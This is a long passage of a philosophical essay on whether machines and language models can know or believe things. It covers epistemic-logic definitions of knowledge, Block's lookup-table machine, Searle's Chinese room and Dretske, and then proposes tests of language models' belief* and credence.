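Suppose one computer sends another a message over an unreliable line. The sender doesn't know that the message arrived, because its local state would be the same if the line had lost it. If an acknowledgement comes back, the sender does know, because it couldn't have the acknowledgement unless the message had arrived. But the second computer doesn't know that its acknowledgement arrived. Another message could confirm this, but then the sender of that message wouldn't know whether it had arrived. Halpern and Moses used this kind of reasoning to prove that some tasks are impossible, such as getting two computers to act at exactly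 the same time when any message between them might be lost.

The definition works equally well for robots. One example is a robot that moves along a line in whole steps and must stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor gives its position as a whole number that is wrong by at most 1, and its local state is only the latest reading.

| Reading | Positions the robot might be at | Does it know it is between 2 and 4? |
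|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | No |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | No |

If the robot is at position 3 and the sensor reads 2, the robot is in the zone but doesn't know it. A robot with a memory could know more. If the sensor reads 2 and the robot then moves exactly one step to the right, its possible positions change from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 4. So if it remembers the reading and the step, it now knows that it is in the zone.

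What the robot knows can also depend on its program. Suppose it starts at 0, moves right one step at a time, takes a reading at each position, and stops at the first reading of 3 or more. It can't stop before the zone, because the sensor reads at most 2 at position 1, and it can't leave the zone, because the sensor reads at least 3 at position 4. If it were told to stop only at exactly 3, it could read 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4, and then roll out of the zone. With the first program, the robot never reaches position 5, so a reading of 4 means that it is at 3 or 4. It therefore knows that it is in the zone, although the sensor is no better than before.

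Unlike Newell's definition, this one guarantees that whatever a component knows is true. The actual situation is one of those in which the component has its present local state, so anything true in all those situations is actually true. A voltage in a simple circuit would be enough for the robot to know that it is between 2 and 4, without an inner sentence saying so. This appealed to Rosenschein because an engineer could prove what a robot knows without making it store sentences and reason from them, which was often too slow for a moving machine.

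Under this definition, components also know what they know, which McCarthy's thermostat didn't. All the situations that match the present one also match each other. So if the robot knows in one of them that it is in the zone, it knows this in all of them, and therefore knows that it knows. By the same argument, if it doesn't know that it is in the zone, it knows that it doesn't know.

### Knowing everything that follows

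If a component knows p, then p is true in every matching situation. Anything that follows logically from p is also true in those situations, so the component knows that too. It also knows every truth of logic and mathematics, since these hold in all possible situations. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. Stalnaker's definition of belief had a similar result.

Cryptography shows how serious the problem is. Some widely used codes rely on a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Everyone can see the product, but nobody can work out the primes in a reasonable time. Yet under the definition, a program that has stored the product knows both primes, because they are the same in every situation in which it has stored that number. If this were knowledge in the ordinary sense, anyone who had the product could break the code.

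Newell faces the same difficulty, since he holds that an agent who knows some axioms knows everything that follows from them. He replies that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is good for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms or add a column of numbers, but bad for predicting what they will know an hour after seeing new mathematical axioms. When it fails, we can turn to a description of how the agent processes information. This is a reasonable way to use the theory, but it doesn't tell us what an agent knows when the approximation fails.

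Other researchers changed the definition. Ronald Fagin and Halpern distinguished implicit knowledge, which the original definition describes, from explicit knowledge, which also requires the agent to be aware of what it knows. Kurt Konolige instead gave each agent a stock of sentences and a limited set of rules for drawing conclusions from them. Hintikka suggested including "impossible" situations, such as one in which the secret primes are different but have the same product. An agent that couldn't rule out such a situation wouldn't know what the primes were.

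These proposals all avoid omniscience, but we have to decide what the agent is aware of, which rules it has or which impossibilities it overlooks. Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi instead looked at what the agent can compute. They included in the local state a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" to questions, and the agent knows p if the procedure answers "yes" to p. If the procedure has to answer within an hour, the program with the large number won't know its prime factors. But if somebody tells it the two primes, it can multiply them and will then know that they are factors. This seems right, although the procedure must also be reliable, or the agent could "know" things that are false.

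### Is this knowledge or a designer's bookkeeping?

None of these repairs specifies which situations count as possible. Suppose the care robot saw the pills go into the second drawer this morning, and nobody has touched them since. If staff sometimes move pills while the robot is charging, there is a possible situation in which its local state is the same but the pills are somewhere else. By this standard, the robot doesn't know where the pills are, even though they haven't moved, and neither does the nurse at lunch. If the sensor on the line could fail completely, the other robot would never know its position from a reading.

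An engineer usually deals with this by leaving out some possibilities, such as that the sensor fails or someone moves the pills, and then proving what the robot knows. Moses and Yoav Shoham proposed making such assumptions explicit. On their account, the robot knows that it is in the zone *if* the sensor is working, and it counts as believing that it is in the zone, relative to that assumption. This is clearer, but it supports the suspicion that "knowledge" here is just the designer's way of keeping track of what she has assumed and proved.

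The designer's choice doesn't make the result arbitrary. McCarthy describes two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil should have bent his knees, the other that he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first was right. They can settle the question because they share a theory of skiing, even if only an approximate one. Similarly, once engineers agree on how far the sensor can err, they can discover that they were wrong about what the robot knows, perhaps when it drives out of the zone.

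A more serious objection is that the definition doesn't require a component to *do* anything with what it knows. If a fuse melts only when the current is too high, by this definition a melted fuse knows that the current was too high. Newell would reject this, because he finds it unclear in what sense a system could have knowledge if we can't think of it as rational. We could combine the two definitions by saying that a machine knows p only if its state rules out the alternatives to p and leads it to act on p in pursuit of its goals. The robot on the line would pass, at least if stopping in the zone is its goal. The melted fuse would fail, and so would the care robot whose pills have moved.

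Even then, the robot on the line doesn't need the idea of knowledge. Its engineer may start with the instruction "stop when you know that you are in the zone", but she programs the robot to "stop when the reading is 3 or more". Other programs do need the idea. Moore (1985), in *A formal theory of knowledge and action*, points out that an agent with a plan must check whether it has all the information the plan requires, as well as whether the plan is physically possible. McCarthy had made a similar point about a program that plans trips, which has to work out what travel agents and airline computers know. Such a program, like its designer, has a record of who knows what, and it uses that record to decide what to do next. For example, if it finds that it doesn't know when a flight leaves, it can ask an airline's computer.

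## Could a system behave exactly like a knower and know nothing?

McCarthy, Dennett and Newell all ascribe beliefs or knowledge to a machine because doing so helps explain what it does. Several philosophers have replied that a machine could do everything a knower does and still know nothing, though they disagree about what it would lack.

### Block's table of conversations

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers first list every conversation of that length in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep those remarks consistent, they might write them all in the character of Block's Aunt Bertha. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence in it. After you reply, it finds the conversations that begin with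 the three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on.

If you tell the machine that the pills are in the second drawer and ask it ten minutes later where to look for them, it will print "in the second drawer", because the programmers listed conversations in which someone tells Aunt Bertha about the pills and later asks her that question. It will also print the name of Austria's capital, conclusions drawn from what you say, and complaints if you ask silly questions.

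Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't tell from them how well he plays. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all, so if he is right, the machine presumably doesn't know anything either.

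Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because it does nothing except look up entries, not because its answers are second-hand. In his view, an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, would be just as unintelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. In support, one might say that the machine can talk about a drawer but can't look in one. But Block thinks programmers could in principle write such a table for a robot too. If the robot's camera produces pictures made of black and white dots, it can receive only a finite number of sequences of pictures in an hour, and the programmers could list a sensible movement for each. Anyone who still thinks the robot's behaviour makes it unintelligent has to say what it would do wrong.

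### How big would the table be?

Suppose a whole conversation is 1,000 characters long, or about 180 words, and each character is one of 30 symbols: the 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks. There are 30 possibilities for the first character, 30 × 30 for the first two, and 30¹⁰⁰⁰ for all 1,000. That is about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible strings, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

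Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁷⁷ would be left. Block mentions a smaller design, a branching tree that stores a single reply to each thing the user might type. If the user types half of the 1,000 characters, the tree still has to cover 30⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁷³⁹.

So nobody will ever build the machine, at least in a universe like ours. Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. His opponents claim that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. If a machine could have that capacity without being intelligent, they are wrong about what intelligence is.

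This is a good defence of the example, but the size of the table still matters when we judge actual machines. A machine that converses well on any topic for an hour can't be using a complete table, so the conversation is evidence that something richer is going on inside it. Short or predictable conversations are weaker evidence. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question about them. The program was only about two hundred lines long, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that a small table combined with tricks like these might imitate many people quite well, since people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble.

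Dennett proposes adding the point about size to the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because whether a machine meets the new condition depends on how it works inside. He also thinks the condition may be too strict, because human minds might use methods that need exponentially growing resources too, but our conversations end before we run out.

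### Why dispositionalists have more to fear

Dispositionalists who consider only outward behaviour have to say that a robot with a complete enough table believes the pills are in the second drawer. In Schwitzgebel's more extreme illustration of their view, a solid piece of balsa wood would think plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act and react just like someone who thinks so. His own theory is less vulnerable to such cases because it also requires a believer to be disposed to have certain experiences. But his substitute concept, belief*, leaves out experience and seems to apply to the robot.

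An account of knowledge as ability has a similar problem. The robot can do everything that someone who knows where the pills are can do, and it doesn't succeed by luck. Ryle seems to have no reason to deny that it knows where they are. Hyman could deny it by saying that the location of the pills is never the robot's *reason* for anything, but he would then have to explain why it isn't.

Functionalists can explain what is missing. The robot with the table keeps track of its place in the table, but that place reflects everything that has happened so far. The robot has no separate record of where the pills are that could guide both the fetching and the answers, or combine with the news that the drawer is locked. For each possible course of events, the programmers worked out what to do about the locked drawer and stored only the result. (Putnam's early version of functionalism is in more danger,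 since it treats a system as being in one total state at a time, and a place in the table is a state of that kind.)

Functionalists can deny that the lookup table thinks without claiming that all thinkers must work as humans do. Block rules out only one kind of processing. He admits that he can't say what makes processing rich enough, though he suggests that it may involve general principles for learning and solving problems.

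### Searle in the Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues against what he calls *strong AI*, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. At the time, a group at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, though the story doesn't mention it. The program could give the same sort of answer.

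Searle imagines himself locked in a room, following a similar program by hand. He knows no Chinese. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses a rulebook in English to choose which Chinese symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions, or that his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, but when he answers in Chinese he knows only which symbols follow which.

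The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The *systems reply* is that Searle is only one part of what runs the program, like the processor in a computer. The whole system also includes the rulebook, the notes and the stored symbols, and on this view it understands Chinese. People who give this reply reject premise 2 because they think Searle isn't running the program by himself, so his not understanding Chinese doesn't show that the whole system doesn't understand it.

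Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". He also finds it hard to believe that combining a person who doesn't understand Chinese with bits of paper could produce a system that does.

Critics reply that there might now be two minds in one head. Suppose somebody asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" David Cole points out that the answers will express beliefs and memories supplied by the program, and Searle won't know what they are, so if there is a mind behind the answers, it isn't his. On this view, premise 1 misstates what strong AI needs to claim, because running the program might create a mind that understands Chinese without giving that understanding to whoever runs it. Jack Copeland makes a related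 point about people whose brains may solve the equations that let them catch a cricket ball, although they can't solve those equations themselves.

These replies show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands it, but they don't show that anything does. Searle fairly objects that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it has the right inputs, outputs and program, and the dispute is about whether those are enough.

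### Putting the room inside a robot

According to the *robot reply*, a computer that only exchanges symbols can't know what a hamburger is, but one in a robot with cameras and arms might. It could learn which things in the world its symbols stand for, as a child does. People who give this reply can accept both of Searle's premises and his conclusion that a program alone isn't enough. They disagree with him only in thinking that a program connected to the world in the right way could be enough.

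Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he sends out move its legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more squiggles. He concludes that the robot doesn't understand anything either. He thinks that if we met such a robot and knew nothing about its workings, it would be reasonable, even irresistible, to credit it with a mind, but that once we found out about the man and his rulebook, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

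Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot may be the wrong sort of connection between its camera and its legs, which doesn't show that every sort is wrong. This seems right, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were. If the right sort of connection links the care robot's stored 2 to drawer two, nobody inside the robot has to know what the 2 stands for.

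Georges Rey added that functionalists never claimed that a good conversational program was enough for understanding. A Chinese speaker sees, acts, makes inferences and has goals, and the room does none of this the way the speaker does. Block's table could also hold a conversation in Chinese, but most functionalists would deny that it understood the language.

Searle says that brains are machines, and that machines made of other materials might also think and understand, just as some chemical other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But such machines would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and he thinks a program alone doesn't supply these. He doesn't say which of the brain's many causal powers matter. Margaret Boden replied that a program isn't purely formal, because it makes a machine do things when it runs.

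### Dretske on what a symbol's meaning does

Searle believes that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who program and use it. Fred Dretske also held that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to a rational agent, but he gave a different account of what they lack. His earlier *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) explains how a state can carry information without anyone to interpret it. Roughly, a signal carries the information that something is the case if the signal's properties depend lawfully on that condition. So the care robot's stored 2 could carry the information that the pills are in drawer two.

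In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske argues that this isn't enough, because the state's meaning must itself help explain what the machine does. Suppose someone shouts "Avalanche!" in the mountains and the noise starts one. The word's meaning has nothing to do with the result, since any other word shouted as loudly would have had the same effect. Similarly, a stored 2 turns on the care robot's motors because of its voltage. The meaning of the 2 explains why the engineer connected that voltage to those motors, but once they are connected, the robot would go to drawer two even if the 2 stood for something else.

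Learning can change this. Imagine a rat that hears a click whenever food is about to arrive. The click puts its brain into a certain state, and after a while this state starts sending the rat to the food tray. The state has this effect because it occurred when food was coming, so what it indicates helps explain what the rat does. Dretske later made this kind of learning central to his theory.

But robots can learn too. Suppose a robot starts out with no connection between its stored numbers and its movements, and training strengthens whichever connections lead it to the pills. Its behavior then has the same explanation as the rat's. The robot's trainers choose what to reward, but so do people who train animals. If this is right, Dretske's objection applies only to machines whose engineers set every connection by hand. Aguilera, in a doctoral thesis on when to ascribe minds to non-human agents,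 argues instead that Dretske's criterion, among others, leads to absurd results because it applies to too many things.

Schwitzgebel thinks that history matters to belief only if having the right dispositions requires it, so a believer might have no causal history at all. For example, an engineer could copy everything in the trained robot's memory into a new robot. The new robot has never learned anything, but it would be strange to say that only the old one knows where the pills are. Dretske could answer that the copy inherits the original's history, since its states have their effects because of what the original learned. That reply wouldn't apply to an identical robot that came about by chance.

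### Must a knower be alive?

Wittgenstein remarked that we can say something sees, hears or is conscious only if it is a living human being or resembles and behaves like one. Peter Hacker, one of his leading interpreters, similarly holds that only living beings can sensibly be said to know things. This is a claim about the concept of knowledge, like the claim that numbers can't be heavy, and not a prediction about what engineers will build. A Wittgensteinian can therefore agree that knowing is like being able to do something and still deny that the care robot knows where the pills are, just as a calendar doesn't know what day it is. On this view, the abilities in question belong to creatures that perceive, want things and get surprised.

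Hacker is right that we learned to use the word "know" with people and animals, but other philosophers have drawn conclusions more favorable to machines from how we use such words. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could say it had implicit knowledge of its language with as much right as we say this of a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that we learn language from one another's overt responses, and says Wittgenstein's arguments suggest that hidden feelings don't matter if someone uses words properly.

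It is also unclear why life should matter. If it matters because living things want, notice and care about what happens, a machine that came to do these things would no longer be a counterexample, and Wittgenstein's phrase "what resembles" seems to allow for such a machine. If it matters because living things grow and metabolize, we need a reason to think that knowing where the pills are depends on growth and metabolism, as being hungry plausibly does. Hacker could say that this requirement is simply part of what "know" means. But that meaning may change if people go on talking about robots as they do now.

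### A knower with no experience

Whether knowing requires consciousness is a separate question. Searle originally wrote about understanding, and only later presented the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness. Running a program might create understanding without consciousness, or a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

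Suppose a care robot has learned that the pills are in the second drawer and uses its record of this in everything it says and does, but has no experiences. On a narrow dispositional theory such as Stalnaker's, it believes that the pills are there. Functionalists will usually agree, unless they think certain feelings are part of the role that defines belief. Schwitzgebel would call the robot at best an in-between believer, like the party planner in Smallville. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terry Horgan holds that nothing is genuinely *about* anything without inner states that have an intrinsic feel. On that view, the robot would have no beliefs, true or false.

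These views about belief don't automatically carry over to knowledge. If Radford was right that Albert knows when Queen Elizabeth died without believing it, the robot might know where the pills are while being only an in-between believer. But if Cook Wilson was right that knowledge is a capacity to be conscious of facts, the robot knows nothing, even if it has beliefs.

Schwitzgebel imagines a speaker who inwardly thinks the opposite of what she asserts. He also imagines someone who acts as if plaid dungarees were hideous, but whose only experience on seeing a pair is the sound of a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that this second person believes they are hideous. This is some evidence that experience matters to belief, but it comes from a case where the person has the wrong experiences, so we can't conclude the same about a robot that has none. Schwitzgebel also accepts that people's intuitions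 differ about beings that behave like us and feel nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that counts against Searle's view. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If everything else in you worked as it should, your experience seems to have made no difference to whether you could add 5 and 7. The encyclopedia also raises a problem about evolution. If creatures without experience behaved exactly like those that truly understand, natural selection couldn't have favoured the ones that understand. Searle's defenders can consistently reply that a difference may be real even if nobody can detect it and it doesn't affect survival, but then we have no way to tell which robots understand anything.

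### What each objection demands

Three imaginary cases show that a system can meet some requirements for knowledge without meeting others. The first is a care robot that works entirely from a table like Block's. The second is a robot that has learned where the pills are and uses a single record of their location in everything it does, but has no experiences. The third is a cell-for-cell duplicate of the nurse that came into existence by accident a minute ago and has just looked in the drawer.

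| What a knower must have | Robot with a table | Trained robot | Duplicate nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inner process richer than looking up entries | No | Yes | Yes |
| A history that gave its states their effects because of what they mean | No | Yes, if training counts as learning | No |
| A body that can sense and act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A living body | No | No | Yes |
| Experience | Presumably not | No | Presumably |

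Block says a knower needs the richer process, and Dretske says it needs the history. People who give the robot reply say it needs a body that can sense and act, and Hacker says the body must be a living one. Horgan says a knower needs experience, as Searle did in his later work. In 1980 Searle asked instead for the brain's causal powers, but he didn't say which ones, so it is hard to tell whether the trained robot could have them. Someone who is sure that the duplicate nurse knows where the pills are should reject the demand for a history. Someone who thinks the trained robot knows has to reject the demands for a living body and for experience, but can still agree with Block about the table.

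## Do language models respond and act as a knower would?

Unlike Block's machine, language models don't look up their replies in a table of complete conversations. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these models write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, and can memorize only a limited amount of that text. The models also sometimes contradict themselves. So a philosopher who thinks that knowing is a matter of what a thing does still has to find out how well language models do what a knower would do.

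### Five conditions for belief*

Belief* is a useful standard here because it leaves the question of consciousness open. According to Schwitzgebel, a language model has the belief* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

1. It consistently gives P, or something close to it, when someone asks directly about P.
2. It often gives P when P bears on something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P, denies something that plainly follows from P, or claims not to know.
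4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it usually writes Q or becomes more likely to write Q later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it gets new evidence against P.

Schwitzgebel left words like "consistently" and "rarely" vague on purpose, just as no exact number of parties makes someone an extravert. The five conditions don't mention truth, so a model could meet them all for the proposition that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It would then have a false belief*, so meeting the conditions is at most part of knowing. Anyone who thinks belief requires dispositions to move around in the world will also say that a model that only produces text can't believe anything, however well it meets the conditions.

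In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models didn't generally meet these conditions. He asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, explaining that manganese has atomic number 25, so the element two places along has number 27, "which is iron". Then it listed manganese, iron and cobalt with their correct numbers and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other attempts it got the answer right or simply got it wrong.

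He also asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. Sometimes it answered waffles, sometimes eggs, and sometimes it wouldn't choose unless he pressed it. This is weaker evidence, because many people have no settled view on that either. For common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, he found the models very stable and good at drawing inferences. He thinks this is probably enough for belief*, but that it is hard to tell where a model's beliefs* stop and its unstable responses start.

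These were informal trials of models that their makers have since replaced. But they suggest that we should ask about a model's beliefs* one proposition at a time. A model might have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France and have no belief* about which element is two places to the right of manganese.

### A test for one proposition

A model that answers "cobalt" to Schwitzgebel's question might have learned only the wording of a sentence in its training text. To find out whether it has the belief*, we would have to ask about the same fact in several different ways. We would also have to ask each question many times, each in a new conversation, because the software picks each token according to probabilities and the answer can vary.

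The table gives one way to do this, with scores out of 20 for two imaginary models. All the scores are invented.

| Test | Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which element is two places to the right of manganese? | 19 | 20 |
| Rewording | Start at manganese and move two elements along. Where are you? | 19 | 13 |
| Inference | Cobalt has atomic number 27. Going by their positions, what is manganese's? | 18 | 9 |
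| Pressure | I'm sure it's nickel. Please correct your answer. | 17 | 4 |
| Use in a task | My drawers hold one element each, in order. Manganese is in drawer 4. Where does this cobalt go? | 18 | 8 |

Model B would score slightly higher than Model A on a quiz of only direct questions. The other rows show that Model B can do little with the fact except repeat it, and that it stops asserting the fact when a user complains. Model A comes close to meeting Schwitzgebel's conditions.

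The test would need two checks. A model that answered "cobalt" to every question about the periodic table would get the direct question right without knowing the answer, so we should also ask which element is two places to the right of iron (nickel). A model might also fail the drawer question because it is bad at counting drawers, so we should give it the same task with elements in an order we have just told it.

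A model with mixed results might score 19 out of 20 in every row except pressure, where it scores 4. Schwitzgebel advises asking whether the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand. A technician who only wants her drawers labelled can say that this model knows where cobalt goes, but a student who plans to argue with it about chemistry shouldn't rely on it.

### Rewording a puzzle and reversing a fact

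Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT has a mind, but they also collect many of its failures. One involves an old puzzle in which a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that can hold only him and one of them. Without him there, the fox will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the grain. ChatGPT solved this easily. When they changed the puzzle so that the boat could hold everything at once, ChatGPT gave the same long series of crossings.

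A model that answers a question correctly but fails on a trivial variation of it looks like a student who has memorized the answer. Millière and Buckner describe two ways a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Its training text may have contained the test question or one very like it, or the model may rely on surface features that usually go with the right answer. They conclude that if a model fails on such a variation, its earlier success didn't reflect real competence.

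Failure can also be misleading. When Cappelen and Dever added an instruction to read the puzzle carefully and not assume that it was a familiar one, ChatGPT put everything in the boat and crossed once. So it could use the information about the boat, but didn't without the reminder. Someone who knows that the boat holds everything should usually not need a reminder. On Schwitzgebel's fourth condition, this is a partial failure, and its seriousness depends on how often it happens.

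Researchers can sometimes rule out memorized answers by controlling a model's training text. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models were trained only on sentences where the subject was right next to the verb. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences with many words between the two. Matching the verb to the nearest noun would have given the wrong result after a phrase such as "the keys to the cabinet", so the models had learned something more general. Nobody can run this kind of check on a commercial chatbot without knowing what is in its training text.

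The best-known failure of inference is the "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise is her son, which is a very simple inference. Yet according to Cappelen and Dever, GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, and questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time.

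Cappelen and Dever doubt that people would do much better. Someone who follows Tom Cruise's career may have a mental file on him that includes his mother's name, but no file on her. The file opens when they are asked about him but not when they are asked about her. Berglund and colleagues themselves mention psychological evidence of a similar effect in people.

Someone asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is has to recall the fact from her name alone, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure of recall rather than inference. We could separate these by asking "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer Tom Cruise's mother?" and, in another conversation, "Is Tom Cruise Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Both questions contain both names. A model that answered yes to one and no to the other would be failing to draw the inference. If it answered yes to both, it would be more like the man who can't recall his old phone number but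 recognizes it in a list.

A model may also be able to state a general truth but not use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes models that define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. Teachers rely on definitions in exams because a person who can define a term can usually use it. If that isn't true of models, a correct definition is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a model than in a student, and we have to rely mainly on the tests of inference and use.

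### Pressure and evidence

Schwitzgebel complains that users can easily coax a model into making a statement and later into retracting it. Cappelen and Dever describe what may be the same tendency as a strength. If ChatGPT says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and a user replies that it was Gareth Evans, ChatGPT admits the mistake, thanks the user and changes its answer. They count this as one of the many ordinary signs that it understands.

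We can't tell from this exchange alone which description is correct, because the user was right and a model that gave in to everyone would have done the same thing. We should also tell a model that has correctly named Evans that the author was McDowell, and see whether it keeps its answer. Comparing how it responds to good and bad corrections shows whether it is responding to evidence.

According to the philosopher Grace Helton, a being that can't change its mind in response to strong evidence has no beliefs. She argues that believers are obliged to revise a belief when they get strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so on her view language models might seem to have no beliefs.

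Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reply that models can learn within a conversation. When a user wants a model to say what nationality Marie Curie was, the model will often do better if the prompt first gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, because the examples show what kind of answer the user wants. In one study they cite, GPT-2, a model from 2019, improved with more examples in much the way a perfect reasoner would according to probability theory.

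This answers Helton's argument only for what the model takes to be true during the conversation. The model starts the next user's conversation without the correction. Goldstein and Levinstein rightly point out that people forget things too. But a person who forgot every correction by the next morning would still have her old mistaken belief, and we would say she could set it aside for a day, not that she had given it up.

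### How strongly does a model believe something?

Ramsey measured people's degrees of belief by offering them bets. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but these probabilities don't directly measure degrees of belief, because each is the probability that a certain token comes next, not that a certain proposition is true. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the other 0.1 may go to "a", as in "a beautiful city", and not to another city.

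Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from tokens to propositions. We ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent to p, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". We then do the same for all the answers that dissent. If the totals are a and d, the model's degree of belief in p, or *credence*, is

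cr(p) = a / (a + d).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked "Is it the case that the pills are in the second drawer?" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, other ways of agreeing 0.10, and all ways of disagreeing 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to replies such as "As an AI, I can't comment on that." Then a is 0.60, d is 0.15, and the credence is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. The probability of "yes" alone, 0.50, would have made the model look much less confident.

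Hofweber and colleagues exclude answers like "I am certain that p" from what determines a model's credence. They want to check whether the model's expressions of confidence match its credence, which would be impossible if those expressions helped to determine it.

Hofweber and colleagues don't think that every language model has credences in this sense. In their view, a state is a belief only if something is wrong with it when it is false. I can imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, but I would be mistaken to believe it, since I'm not. A model that has only learned to predict text is doing its job if it predicts that a flat-earther's essay will go on to deny that the earth is round. Its inner states are defective if they lead to bad predictions, not if they are false. If a company later rewards the model for truthful answers, this may change what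 those states are for, and so turn them into beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they think is true.

If these numbers are credences, a rational model's credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. We can check this by also asking whether the pills are *not* in the second drawer. If the model gives 0.8 that they are and 0.6 that they aren't, the total is 1.4. One possible explanation is that the model tends to say yes to any question, in which case the 0.8 would reflect that tendency as much as any information about where the pills are.

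Another approach, closer to Ramsey's, starts with choices. Wilder, who writes about what he calls LLM psychology, thinks it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system if its behaviour is coherent enough to predict from what it believes, wants and has been told. He adds that we need some standard of rationality to compare the behaviour with, because we could explain any behaviour by ascribing sufficiently strange beliefs and desires.

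Wilder and his student Khurram Yamin tried this with simple tasks in which a model doesn't know some fact and has to choose from a short list of actions. One requirement they tested is that a belief should sum up all the agent's information. Suppose we measure an agent's credence that the pills are in the drawer as 0.8 on a hundred occasions, and they are there on 80 of them. If 0.8 sums up its information, the agent should open the drawer at about the same rate whether or not the pills are there, say on 72 of the 80 occasions when they are and 18 of the 20 when they aren't. If it opens the drawer on 78 of the 80 and only 5 of the 20, its choices depend on information that the 0.8 leaves out.

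Wilder reports that language models, especially the stronger ones, come close to meeting conditions of this kind. He concludes that describing them as having beliefs is useful, at least in such tasks. His results are some of the best evidence that models act in line with degrees of belief, but he cautions that the tasks were simple and that the idea may hold up less well in harder ones.

We have three possible measures of how strongly a model believes something: the probability it gives to "yes", the confidence it expresses in words, and the choices it makes. The definitions don't guarantee that these will agree. Choices also raise Ramsey's problem that a bet reveals someone's credence only if we know what she wants. An experimenter can instruct a model to win as many points as possible, but if it then bets badly, we have to decide whether it had the wrong credence or didn't follow the instruction.

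People's credences are also hard to measure. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), the blogger Jessica imagines a speaker trying to present a study of how models make medical decisions to an audience that objects to the word "beliefs" and then to every substitute she offers. The speaker answers that people's reported beliefs depend on how researchers ask for them, often break the rules of probability, and don't always explain their decisions. If she is right, a mismatch among the three measures doesn't by itself show that a model has no beliefs.

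### Playing games and writing code
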